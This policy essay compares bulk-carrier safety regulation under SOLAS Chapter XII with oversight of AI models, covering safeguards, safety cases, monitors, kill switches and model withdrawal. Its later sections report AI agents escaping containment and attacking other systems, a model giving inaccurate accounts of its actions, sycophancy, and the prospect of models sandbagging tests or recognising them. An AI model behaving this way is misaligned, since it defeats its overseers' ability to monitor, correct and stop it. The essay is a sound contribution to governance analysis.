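Under Chapter XII, a new single-side-skin ship at least 150 metres long, designed for cargoes of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre or more, must survive the flooding of any one hold. It must stay afloat in a stable position, and its structure must withstand the water, including the force of its movement in the hold. A ship counts as new if the yard laid its keel on or after 1 July 1999.

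IMO's *Additional Safety Measures for Bulk Carriers*, the text of the chapter, specifies much of what the designer must assume. The water in the hold rises to the level of the sea outside. Below that level it fills 90 per cent of a loaded hold or 95 per cent of an empty one, unless the designer has a figure for the particular cargo. These assumptions make it possible to calculate the load. The pressure of still water is

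*p* = *ρgh*

where *ρ* is the density of seawater (1,025 kilograms per cubic metre), *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and *h* is the depth. A laden capesize ship sits nearly 18 metres deep, so the foot of a bulkhead might be 15 metres below the surface. The pressure there is about 151 kilopascals, or 15 tonnes on every square metre. The designer adds the effects of the cargo and the moving water, then checks whether the bulkhead would hold.

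The rules for existing ships are narrower. They apply to single-side-skin ships of 150 metres or more that carry cargoes of at least 1,780 kilograms per cubic metre, which include bauxite and cement as well as iron ore. These ships need to survive flooding of only the foremost hold. The bulkhead between the first two holds and the double bottom under the first must be strong enough to withstand this, because IACS had found these were the most vulnerable places.

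An owner whose ship fell short could strengthen it or accept limits on how much heavy cargo it carried and how the crew spread the load between holds. A ship with such limits must have a solid triangle, 500 millimetres along each edge, painted amidships on both sides of the hull in a contrasting colour, so anyone at a loading terminal can see that restrictions apply. The shipper must declare the cargo's density. If the ship does not meet all the rules for heavy cargo, an accredited laboratory must verify any declared density between 1,250 and 1,780 kilograms per cubic metre, which makes it harder to pass off a heavy ore as a slightly lighter one.

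Some older ships had too few bulkheads to survive a flooded hold, however strong the steel. Flag states could exempt these ships if the owner accepted more thorough yearly inspections of the forward hold, fitted water alarms and prepared the crew to evacuate.

The oldest ships had to comply first. Ships aged 15 to 19 in July 1999 had until their next periodical survey, and no later than July 2002. Younger ships had to comply at their first periodical survey after turning 15, and before turning 17. A ship whose construction began just before the cut-off could therefore carry iron ore without a stronger bulkhead until about 2016. The schedule put the ships most likely to sink first and spread the work over many years, but it left some crews relying on a bulkhead that regulators already knew might fail.

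The 2004 revision, in force from July 2006, extended the flooding rule to most new double-side-skin ships. The two skins must be at least a metre apart, with room for a surveyor to get through. On new ships of either type that carry cargo of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre or more, normal loading and unloading equipment must not be able to cause dangerous damage. If one stiffening member fails, the whole stiffened panel must not immediately collapse.

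The revision also restricted the loading of ore in every other hold. Once a single-side-skin ship is ten years old, it may not sail close to fully loaded with heavy cargo while any hold is nearly empty, unless it meets the newer strength standards. The IMO wanted to reduce the shear and bending forces on these ships.

### Shared rules and the IMO's audit of them

Classification societies set the structural details that Chapter XII leaves out, such as the thickness of individual plates and frames. Since April 2006, IACS members have used common structural rules for new bulk carriers and oil tankers. IACS (2022) explains that the first versions for the two ship types used different technical approaches. A harmonised version replaced them for ships contracted from July 2015.

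Classification societies that share rules can also share a mistake, and the IMO's goal-based standards, adopted in 2010, are a check on this. The IMO had concluded that prescriptive rules, which tell designers exactly what to do, were inadequate for new kinds of ship. It now sets the goals and the functions a structure must perform, and the societies write the detailed rules. Independent audit teams appointed by the IMO's Secretary-General then check those rules against the goals and report to the Maritime Safety Committee. The standards cover bulk carriers and tankers of at least 150 metres contracted from July 2016. They still contain specific requirements, such as a design life of at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions.

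In May 2016 the committee confirmed that the rules of 12 IACS members conformed. But according to DNV's *Updates of the IACS Common Structural Rules (CSR)*, the IMO's audit also found that the rules' assumptions about how crews operate ships in heavy weather were insufficient. IACS improved the rules in response, although yards could use the earlier version for ships ordered in the first year. The new version became mandatory for contracts signed from July 2017.

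### Formal safety assessment

Formal safety assessment gave the IMO a way to choose between possible rules by comparing safety measures on their cost and the risk they would remove. The United Kingdom introduced the idea at the IMO in 1993, according to IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), which lists seven such studies of bulk carriers. Japan's *Report on FSA Study on Bulk Carrier Safety* (2002) followed all five steps of the method.

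Japan began by identifying hazards, which fourteen experts scored for frequency and severity. Each extra point meant roughly ten times as many events or ten times as many deaths, so adding the two scores amounted to multiplying frequency by harm. Dents in the hold's plating during loading ranked first, followed by wave impact on the forward side plating. Rapid corrosion of the hold frames tied for third.

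The second step was to measure the risk. Japan's records covered 89,900 ship-years, where one ship-year is one ship in service for a year, and contained 237 serious flooding casualties:

237 ÷ 89,900 = 0.0026

The rate was about 2.6 accidents per 1,000 ship-years. Japan called this an upper bound because flooding was only presumed in a few cases. The same group of accidents killed 1,031 people, or 0.0115 per ship-year. Over a 25-year life, that is an expected 0.29 deaths per ship.

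Japan compared the risk with two limits, one above which it would be intolerable and one below which it would be negligible. A risk between the limits should be made "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting measures whose cost is not out of proportion to their benefit. Japan judged that the risk for bulk carriers would stay near the top of this middle range even after chapter XII had taken full effect.

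Third, the experts considered possible measures. For most of them, they went through past casualties and judged whether the measure would have helped, counting a probable success as one and a possible success as a half. They used a model of structural failure to estimate the benefit of thicker frames. The fourth step was to calculate the gross cost of averting a fatality:

Gross cost of averting a fatality = added cost ÷ reduction in expected deaths

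The fifth was to make recommendations.

### Double sides or thicker frames

The figures for a new capesize ship in Japan's *Cost Effectiveness Analysis* show how the method works. Japan estimated that there would be 0.0175 deaths a year on such a ship once enhanced surveys were in place. Chapter XII and stronger hatch covers would together remove 80 per cent of this risk, leaving 0.0035 deaths a year, or 0.0875 over 25 years. The table compares two ways to reduce the remaining risk.

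| | Double side skin | 2 mm more steel on hold frames |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the remaining risk removed | 73.3% | 38.0% |
| Expected lives saved per ship | 0.0643 | 0.0333 |
| Added cost | $1,366,000 | $49,000 |
| Cost per life saved | About $21 million | About $1.5 million |

Averaged over all ship sizes, the cost per life saved was $15.9 million for double sides and $0.7 million for a larger corrosion margin, meaning extra steel that can rust away before the frame becomes too weak. Japan therefore recommended the larger margin, along with better control of corrosion in service, and advised against making double sides mandatory.

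More than a third of the cost of double sides was income lost because the ship could carry less cargo. Japan's team included this loss only after a long discussion, but without it, double sides would still cost about $13.5 million per life saved. A more serious objection is that double sides would save nearly twice as many lives. A government could reasonably prefer them for that reason, but each additional life saved would cost about $42 million.

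The result also depends on which measure comes first. Before chapter XII, double sides on a capesize ship would have cost only $4.3 million per life saved, because there was more risk for them to remove. If chapter XII and the stronger hatch covers removed only 40 per cent of the risk instead of 80, adding double sides after chapter XII would cost about $7 million per life saved. The estimated cost per life saved of a new rule can therefore depend heavily on experts' guesses about how well the previous one worked.

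Historical records can also lead regulators to neglect a rare cause. Japan found nine casualties that began with the failure of deck fittings, only one of them a total loss, and gave such fittings low priority. The IMO's 2002 *Application of IACS unified requirements S26, S27, S30 and S31* nevertheless urged governments to apply IACS standards for small hatches, foredeck fittings, the fastening of hatch covers and the renewal of corroded side frames.

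Japan lists other limitations, including rough estimates of how much each measure would help and the omission of human error. *Formal Safety Assessment* (2012), an academic review, finds deficiencies both in the method and in how people had applied it.

Contrary to what Japan had recommended, the IMO's safety committee decided in December 2002 to require double sides on new bulk carriers over 150 metres, and therefore dropped the proposal for a larger corrosion margin. Greece then criticised the safety studies and commissioned a review from Strathclyde University. In May 2004 the committee voted 32 to 22, with 15 abstentions, to remove the requirement, according to The Motorship's *Double side skin no longer mandated for bulk carriers*. The article lists Japan among the supporters of mandatory double sides, despite the conclusion of Japan's own study.

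Neither decision dealt with the ships Japan had considered most urgent, those under 150 metres, which had a higher risk and were not subject to chapter XII's flooding rules. Double sides on new ships of this size would have cost only $1.3 million per life saved, and thicker frames about $0.1 million. Formal safety assessment allowed such comparisons, but governments still decided by vote.

### From the losses to a binding rule

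An adopted change to SOLAS normally enters into force unless enough governments object, a procedure called tacit acceptance. Earlier treaties typically required two thirds of governments to actively accept an amendment. IMO's *Conventions* notes that not enough governments accepted any of the amendments adopted to the 1960 version of SOLAS between 1966 and 1973. Amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months to enter into force.

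| Step | Date | Time since the end of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| IACS members begin enhanced surveys | July 1993 | 1½ years |
| SOLAS makes enhanced surveys mandatory | January 1996 | 4 years |
| Governments adopt chapter XII | November 1997 | 6 years |
| Chapter XII binds new ships | July 1999 | 7½ years |
| Common structural rules apply to new contracts | April 2006 | 14 years |
| The last existing ships must comply with chapter XII | About 2016 | About 25 years |
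| Goal-based standards apply to new contracts | July 2016 | 24½ years |

A binding design rule took effect about nine years after the losses of 1990 and seven and a half years after the end of 1991. Tacit acceptance could affect only the last nineteen months of that delay. Most of it came earlier, while investigators studied the losses and governments agreed on what to require.

AI regulators would have to work faster. In mid-2019, seven and a half years before December 2026, OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, partly for fear that people would use it to produce misleading text. A design rule based on that model would have done little to address AI agents that break into computer systems.

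### Could AI safeguards survive one failure?

The principle behind chapter XII, restated for AI, is that if any one safeguard fails, the others should still prevent a catastrophe. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the safeguards might be its training to refuse, software that screens its answers, and checks on who may use it. For an agent working inside a company, they might be a sandbox, a monitor, and a rule that a person must approve certain actions.

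In one respect, it would be easier to test whether an AI system stays safe when a safeguard fails than whether a ship survives flooding. Ship designers rely on calculations because nobody floods a laden bulk carrier as a test. AI testers can switch off the screening software and try to misuse the model, then switch it back on and repeat the test with another safeguard disabled.

AI inspectors have no equivalent of *p* = *ρgh*, the formula for water pressure at a given depth, to specify how hard they should attack a system during testing. The water in a flooded hold can rise only as high as the sea outside, which limits the pressure, but an attacker can always try a new method or spend another month. A regulator could set a minimum attack time, but no theory connects that time to what real attackers can do.

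Safeguards may also fail together. Suppose each of three safeguards lets through one dangerous request in 100. If they fail independently, a given pair both fail on one request in 10,000, and all three fail on one in a million. But if one dangerous request in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats all three, at least one in 1,000 gets through, and adding the third safeguard barely helps. The bulkheads of a flooding ship had a similar weakness. A "survive one failure" rule for AI would therefore have to require safeguards that work in different ways, and testers would have to look for attacks that defeat several at once.

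### Comparing AI safeguards by cost

Formal safety assessment would be much harder to use for AI because it requires an estimate of the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people. Calculating the cost per life saved requires an estimate of how likely the disaster is without the safeguard.

| Yearly chance of the disaster without the safeguard | Expected lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
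|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | $100 million |

The safeguard could be clearly worth its cost or far too expensive, and AI has nothing like the 89,900 ship-years of records that would help a regulator tell which.

Part of the method can still work without that number. Double sides cost 28 times as much as thicker frames but removed only 1.9 times as much of the risk, so each life saved by double sides cost about 14 times as much. This ratio does not depend on the original death rate. An AI regulator could rank safeguards against the same danger by their cost and the share of attacks they stop, both of which testers can estimate. The ranking would be useful only if the test attacks resembled real ones, and it would not show how much a developer should spend in total.

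### Safety frameworks and safety cases

The closest equivalent to design rules for frontier AI is a developer's safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the developer will test for, the thresholds at which they become serious, and the safeguards it will then apply. The main difference from the ship regime is that one company does nearly all of this work.

| Task | Bulk carriers | Frontier AI in the United States |
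|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | The IMO | Mostly the developer |
| Write detailed rules | Classification societies | The developer |
| Check the rules against the goal | Audit teams appointed by the IMO | No public body has to |
| Check the product against the rules | A classification society | The developer, with outside evaluators if it agrees |

California's SB 53 makes developers publish their frameworks, so outsiders can see when a company breaks its own rules. But nobody has to approve the thresholds, and a developer that is about to cross one can rewrite it. The European Union's approach is closer to the IMO's. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories write their own frameworks and report on each model to the AI Office, which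 can question whether the frameworks are adequate.

A safety case goes further than a framework by giving a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer might make in *Safety Cases* (2024). The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do serious harm. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

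METR's review of Anthropic's risk report relied most on the first argument, which is the easiest to test but stops working as models become more capable. The developer would then have to depend more on controls or on the model's trustworthiness. A "survive one failure" test could provide some of the evidence for controls, but trustworthiness is hard to establish for a model that can recognise tests.

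A safety case lets the developer choose its methods, much as goal-based standards do for classification societies. It can also become a way to justify a decision already made. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, but it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. An AI regulator could reduce this danger by paying an independent team to write the strongest case against release.

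It should also keep every safety case in one place. IACS complained in 2026 that the IMO's safety assessments were scattered across the papers of different meetings, and that links to some of them could expire. These problems make earlier studies harder to learn from and their risk models harder to reuse. AI developers would want to keep some details secret, but a regulator could hold the full versions and publish the rest.

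### Removing a danger during training

Strengthening a bulkhead changes the ship itself, while many AI safeguards are separate from the model. Developers can also try to make the model itself less dangerous. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

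Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone can now run the model without screening software. Removing the material from the training data has an advantage over screening here because the effect of the removal is part of the weights. But the removal undid only about a sixth of the increase over the previous model. With some effort and skill, someone could also train the published model on the missing material.

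A prescriptive rule might require developers to remove such material, and an inspector could check the training records. Kimi K3.1 Pro might comply and still be very good at hacking. A goal-based rule could set a maximum score and let the developer decide how to stay below it. If the maximum were the previous model's 33 per cent, Kimi K3.1 Pro would exceed it by 48 points. That rule would address the regulator's concern more directly, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. The skill that helps attackers also helps people who repair software.

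Chapter XII lets a weaker ship keep trading with restrictions on its cargo. A regulator could similarly compromise by allowing a model with strong hacking skills to work for approved security teams but not for the general public. The developer could enforce this while it controlled access to the model. After it published the weights, the restriction would be little more than a label, with nobody checking who used the model.

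### Goals, detailed rules and the speed of change

Goal-based standards suit AI in one way, since a rule that names a particular test or training method may soon be obsolete. But somebody has to verify that the detailed rules achieve the goal. IMO auditors could use well-established engineering to examine how the common structural rules treated waves, corrosion and fatigue. Nobody can yet do the same for a goal such as "the model will not deceive its overseers", so an auditor could not reliably dispute a developer's claim to have met it.

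Prescriptive rules are better for the parts of AI safety that inspectors can already check, such as logs, near-miss reports and access to the weights. For dangerous capabilities and behaviour, a law could set a goal and require a safety case, with pass marks that a regulator can update. Licensed private regulators, which Hadfield and Clark propose, could write the detailed rules.

To keep pace, a legislature would have to leave the technical details out of the law. Shipping already does some of this. IACS members began enhanced surveys two and a half years before SOLAS made them mandatory, and the 2002 resolution on hatches and deck fittings urged governments to apply standards IACS had already written. If the law gave an AI regulator the power to set tests, the regulator could revise them every few months without new legislation. It would need to publish its reasons and consult outsiders,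 because frequent changes give companies more chances to lobby for weaker tests.

AI regulators do have one advantage over the IMO, because developers replace models faster than owners replace ships. A bulk carrier may trade for 25 years, so the IMO had to choose between costly alterations to old ships and a long wait for new ones. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a standard that applied only to new models could cover most of what people use within a year or two. It would not cover older models whose weights are already public.

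## Alarms, early abandonment and withdrawing a model

A surveyor can miss a crack, and an older ore carrier is only required to survive flooding of its foremost hold. The IMO's last safeguards are therefore for cases where inspection and design have failed and water is already coming in. They are alarms, pumps that the crew can start from a safe place, better lifeboats, and advice to masters on when to prepare to abandon ship. An AI model that passes inspection may also turn out to be dangerous in use, so its developer needs a way to notice the danger and stop the model.

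### Water alarms and pumps

Crew on the bridge cannot see water at the bottom of a closed hold. According to the IMO, the British report on the *Derbyshire* recommended alarms to detect it, and in December 2002 the IMO made them compulsory on bulk carriers of any age. Existing ships needed them by their first survey of any kind after 1 July 2004, so owners had about a year from that date. Some existing ships had until about 2016 to meet the strength rules.

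SOLAS regulation XII/12 requires alarms at two water levels in each hold. The first is half a metre above the floor, and the second is at least 15 per cent of the hold's depth but never more than 2 metres. The IMO also requires alarms in ballast tanks and dry spaces near the bow, where flooding had greatly increased the danger to the *Derbyshire*'s first hatch cover.

How much warning the crew gets depends on the size of the hole. Water enters at roughly

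*Q* = 0.6 × *A* × √(2*gh*)

where *Q* is the flow in cubic metres per second, *A* is the area of the hole, *h* is its depth below the surface and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The 0.6 allows for the narrowing of the jet. The table applies this to a hole 10 metres down, in an invented empty hold with a floor 30 metres square. Ore would take up some of the space, so the water would rise faster.

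| Hole | First alarm (0.5 m) | Second alarm (2 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm × 10 cm | After 1 hour 29 minutes | After 5 hours 57 minutes |
| 1 m × 1 m | After 54 seconds | After 3 minutes 34 seconds |

With the small hole, the crew has more than four hours between alarms to find out what is wrong, but less than three minutes if a square metre of plating has gone.

IMO's *Performance standards for water level detectors on bulk carriers* (2004) addresses ways an alarm might fail or a tired officer might ignore it. The alarms for the two water levels must sound different. The officer can mute the sound but cannot turn off the light until the water falls. The system must check itself for faults and have two independent power supplies. Manufacturers must test the sensors in a slurry that is half solids by weight, immersing them ten times without cleaning the filter. Crews may override the alarm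 only in holds and tanks that carry ballast water, and it must switch back on automatically once the space is empty.

The alarms cover only part of the ship. The ore carrier *Stellar Daisy*, a converted oil tanker, sank in the South Atlantic in 2017 with the loss of 22 of its 24 crew. Flooding probably began in a port ballast tank and spread rapidly, according to FreightWaves' *Stellar Daisy casualty investigation report released*. Among ballast tanks, Regulation XII/12 requires alarms only in those forward of the collision bulkhead, the strong wall behind the bow, and this tank was further aft.

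Under Regulation XII/13, the crew must be able to start the pumps for the tanks and dry spaces near the bow from an enclosed space. They must be able to reach that space without crossing an open deck, because waves may be sweeping the foredeck when the pumps are most needed. A smaller vessel, the Scottish trawler *Opportune*, shows why the position of the controls matters. Its engine room flooded in March 2024, and the crew could not run the electric bilge pumps from outside it. MarineLink's *Cause of Trawler Flooding Uncertain* reports that the skipper raised the alarm and all eight people left in good time. Helicopters rescued them uninjured.

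### Lifeboats and suits

A conventional lifeboat hangs at the ship's side, and the crew has to lower it to the water. This takes time and may be impossible if the ship is leaning over. A free-fall lifeboat sits on a ramp at the stern. The crew straps in, releases the boat and drops clear of the ship.

The IMO made free-fall lifeboats mandatory for bulk carriers built from July 2006. Existing ships had to add alarms and remote pump controls but could keep their old lifeboats, according to the texts collected with IMO's *Adoption of amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* (2002). Immersion suits, which keep a person afloat and slow the loss of body heat, were easier to supply, and in December 2002 the IMO decided to require them on all ships.

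### What masters should do

Equipment helps only if the crew uses it early enough. IMO's *Guidelines on early assessment of hull damage and possible need for abandonment* (MSC/Circ.1143, 2004) begins with a finding from the casualty records that in many cases masters seemed unaware they were in imminent danger. Ships often sank too quickly to send a distress signal.

Masters should suspect a breach in the hull as soon as the ship sits or moves unusually. A sudden lean may mean flooding, and jerky sideways movements may come from water sloshing in a hold. More water than usual on the foredeck may mean that the bow is sinking lower. A lower bow is hard to see from a bridge at the stern, so the circular suggests comparing the horizon with a known point on the foremast.

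The second step, which the master should take on "identifying or even suspecting" damage, is to call everyone to emergency stations and get the evacuation equipment ready. Any suspicion also justifies contacting a rescue centre early and sending an urgency signal, which warns others of a serious problem. The master upgrades this to a distress signal once the damage is confirmed.

The circular covers investigation only after the preparations, which investigation must not delay. Crews should use instruments, cameras and floodlights rather than send people on deck. If someone has to go, at least two should go together, in harnesses and in constant radio contact. If the hull may be damaged, nobody should go onto a deck that waves regularly submerge.

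Abandoning ship is a separate decision, and only the master can order it. If the ship has run aground, staying aboard may be safer, because people in a lifeboat launched near a rocky shore in bad weather could die. The accommodation block usually lasts long enough for helicopters to arrive, even if the ship has broken in two.

IMO's *Guidance on early abandonment of bulk carriers* (2003), an earlier draft, suggested posting the advice on the bridge. The final version instead recommends that companies write guidance for each ship and show it to every crew member during training. This is better because an engineer who has read it will understand why the master is mustering the crew over a suspicion.

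The IMO circular is only advice, and others have made it stricter. A Nautical Institute leaflet based on it recommends notifying the authorities of distress at the first water alarm. It says everyone except the investigators and those who keep the ship running should then go to the abandon-ship stations. At the second alarm, the investigators should go there too.

A bulk carrier's crew can have very little time to abandon ship. The *Bulk Jupiter* sank off Vietnam in January 2015 with 19 people on board, and only the chief cook survived, according to the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *BMA Investigation Report Loss of the Bulk Jupiter* (2020). The ship sank only minutes after the general alarm, according to the cook's account as the owners relayed it in Seatrade Maritime's *Bulk Jupiter sinking 'happened very fast'*.

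### Why preparation should not wait for proof

The circular separates preparing to leave the ship from leaving it, because a false alarm that sends the crew to their stations loses them an hour's sleep, while a needless launch in a storm may kill people. The master can therefore prepare on weak evidence and wait for better evidence before ordering everyone off.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a response costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *H* if the danger is real. The response is worth taking when the probability of danger, *p*, is greater than *C*/*H*. The figures below are invented.

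| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call in the response team and get an earlier version ready | $100,000 | $200 million, because withdrawal would be quicker | 0.05% |
| Withdraw the model | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |

If the developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, it should prepare to withdraw the model but keep it running while investigating. Nobody can estimate these probabilities accurately, but the threshold for preparing is so far below the threshold for withdrawing that a rough guess is often enough to justify preparing.

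In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the formal tests and a trial with users looked good. Three days after the release, it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even without a measurement to support them.

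### Alarms for a model in use

A water alarm goes off at a fixed level, which the IMO chose in advance. AI developers can also choose some warning signs before an emergency. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, lists the high-risk capabilities that the company tracks and includes incident monitoring among its methods of looking for new ones. Other commitments are much vaguer. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us", but an engineer could not tell from this promise when to raise the alarm.

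False alarms are a much bigger problem for AI than for ships. Suppose people use a model ten million times a day and the monitor wrongly flags one use in 10,000. Staff would face 1,000 false alarms a day and might soon stop taking them seriously. If the false alarms are independent, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about 32 (√1,000), so 1,200 flags in a day would be a clear sign that something had changed. The developer could set the first alarm level at 1,200 flags a day and have people examine a sample of the flagged uses when the total reaches it.

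A count of this kind would miss a single disastrous event, so some events should trigger the second level immediately, such as an agent reaching a network it has no permission to use. The ship standards also suggest that a monitor should raise an alarm when it stops working, and that staff should not be able to silence its alarms permanently.

An inspector could check all of this before release. After detectors are installed on a ship, someone tests them by simulating water at each level and confirming that the right alarm sounds. An AI inspector could feed known examples of bad behaviour to the monitor and time how long a person takes to respond. This would measure the developer's readiness without requiring a theory of what happens inside the model.

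### Restricting, rolling back and stopping

A developer that controls access to a model has more choices than a ship's master, who can only keep the crew aboard or order it off. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, says a developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove features, ban certain uses, or shut the model down completely. It advises developers to keep control over access and to warn business customers in advance that they may take these steps.

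The table is a suggested AI version of the IMO's advice to masters.

| On a ship | With an AI model |
|---|---|
| Call the crew to emergency stations | Call in the response team, preserve the logs and get the previous version ready |
| Send an urgency signal | Give the regulator and the most exposed customers early, confidential notice |
| Investigate from a safe place while preparing to leave | Study the logs and test a copy in isolation, while reducing what the live model can do |
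| Upgrade to a distress signal | File a formal report and warn anyone at risk |
| Order the crew off | Roll back or shut down the model |

A developer can sometimes fix the problem without replacing the model. In July 2025 xAI temporarily stopped its chatbot Grok from posting written replies on the social network X after Grok praised Hitler. The company blamed a change to code outside the model. The response team therefore needs a record of recent changes to instructions and software as well as to the weights.

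On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing were attacking Hugging Face, and moved to shut them down. It paused training for two weeks and announced better controls on 18 August. On 20 September, another agent reached the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and paused their training again, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

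This time OpenAI set conditions for restarting. It had to confirm that the gap was closed and then let testers attack the system again. That is better than waiting a fixed period, but OpenAI still decided whether it had met its own conditions. A regulator could require an outside inspector to confirm that the conditions had been met, much as a port officer checks the repairs before releasing a detained ship.

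Stopping these models was relatively easy because they were still in training or testing. The master of a sinking ship cannot halt the sinking, repair the ship where it is and carry on. Since a pause is reversible, a developer should be willing to order one on weaker evidence than a master would need to abandon ship.

### Who gives the order

The circular leaves the decision to abandon ship to the master because a wrong order could kill people. Another SOLAS rule forbids the owner to prevent the master from making a decision necessary for safety at sea. An AI company could likewise authorize an officer to stop a model, and the law could protect that officer from dismissal for doing so. But a master is on board and shares the danger, while an AI officer may own stock that would lose value if the model were stopped.

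Several people on different shifts should each be able to pause a model alone, instead of one person having sole authority as a ship's master does. Pausing is usually safe and easy to undo. Restarting is riskier, so it should require more people to agree.

The officer also needs a kill switch that works. OpenAI's failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A developer should test its switch regularly and record how long it takes to stop every running copy, including background tasks and any accounts that agents use on other systems. The IMO similarly advises crews to practise shutting down machinery, because running machinery can hinder the launch of lifeboats.

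Some developers also want the model itself to cooperate. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft published in September, would require models to accept shutdown. It would also require them to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

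A model trained to accept shutdown would make an emergency easier to handle, especially if it controlled equipment that needed to stop in a safe order. But the shutdown switch should not depend on the model's cooperation. An inspector who saw the model accept shutdown in a test could not be sure it would do the same in an emergency, because it might have recognised the test.

The response team cannot rely on a model's explanation of what it did, so investigators need logs that the model cannot alter. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model could give inaccurate accounts of its actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

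### Legal duties to report and withdraw

A master calls the rescue centre as soon as they suspect trouble, because rescuers need time to arrive. AI reporting rules are slower. California's SB 53 normally allows 15 days to report an incident. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers sign voluntarily, sets the deadline for a first report according to the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

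These deadlines are reasonable for reporting what happened but too long for a warning. A law could add an equivalent of the urgency signal by requiring developers to send a short, confidential notice within hours of a serious suspicion. Developers would resist this if a notice could count as an admission of fault, so the law should let them cancel a notice without penalty if the suspicion proves wrong.

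Outsiders may otherwise wait months to learn of incidents, as they did with OpenAI. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company revealed six incidents on 16 September and began a new process for reporting problems internally. Other incidents from June became public only in late September, according to a BBC report that forum user lamplighter (2026) reposted in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*.

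Duties to withdraw a model are weaker than duties to report. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system as soon as they have reason to think it breaks the rules. This is close to the IMO's principle of acting on suspicion. But the duty does not cover general-purpose models as such. For those, the Act leaves it to the European Commission to request a withdrawal.

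California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to build in the ability to shut it down fully. SB 53, a later and narrower law, requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but lets the developers decide what that response is.

### People outside the ship

Abandoning ship gives up the vessel to save the people on board. But most of the people an AI model endangers may never have used it, such as the customers of a bank whose network an agent attacks. They have no equivalent of a crew's muster or immersion suits, and they may not know that the model exists. The developer therefore has to warn people it has no contract with, probably through a government agency that can quickly reach banks, hospitals and power companies.

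Withdrawing a model can also harm people who depend on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and restored it for paying users within days after many complained. That was a commercial decision about a product people liked. A hospital using a model to sort urgent cases, or a company using one to defend its network during an attack, would have a much stronger reason to object to a sudden shutdown.

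The IMO's exception for ships aground suggests how to handle such cases. If stopping the model at once would be more dangerous than keeping it running, the developer could keep a restricted version available to named users and cut off everyone else. SB 1047 would similarly have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Any large customer could abuse such an exception by calling itself critical, so a regulator should approve the list of named users before release and require everyone on it to practise working without the model.

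Returning to the previous version causes less disruption, provided it does not have the same fault. Both versions may have it, because developers often build successive versions from the same base model and similar training data. The response team should test the old version for the fault before switching users back.

### Models that cannot be recalled

None of these responses can retrieve weights that the developer has already published. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released the weights of WizardLM-2, then took them down about a day later because it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and posted copies. The omission was minor and the model was not especially dangerous, but a dangerous model would have spread the same way.

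Google's withdrawal of Gemma, a family of models with public weights, had a similar limit. In November 2025 the company removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, after a US senator complained that the model had invented a serious allegation against her. This made Gemma harder for casual users to find but did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

Publishing a model's weights, like launching a lifeboat in a storm, may turn out well but can't be reversed. A developer should therefore need stronger evidence to publish the weights than to offer the same model through its own servers. One practical rule would be a waiting period in which the developer runs the model under its own control, watches for faults and shows that it can fix them. The inspector could then examine several months of real use before approving publication.

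A waiting period before a model's weights are published would hold back researchers and small companies that rely on public weights, and it would delay outside researchers who can find faults the developer missed. Some problems would also go unnoticed during the wait, since people can retrain a published model in ways that the developer's servers never allowed. Inspectors would have to test retrained versions during the waiting period.

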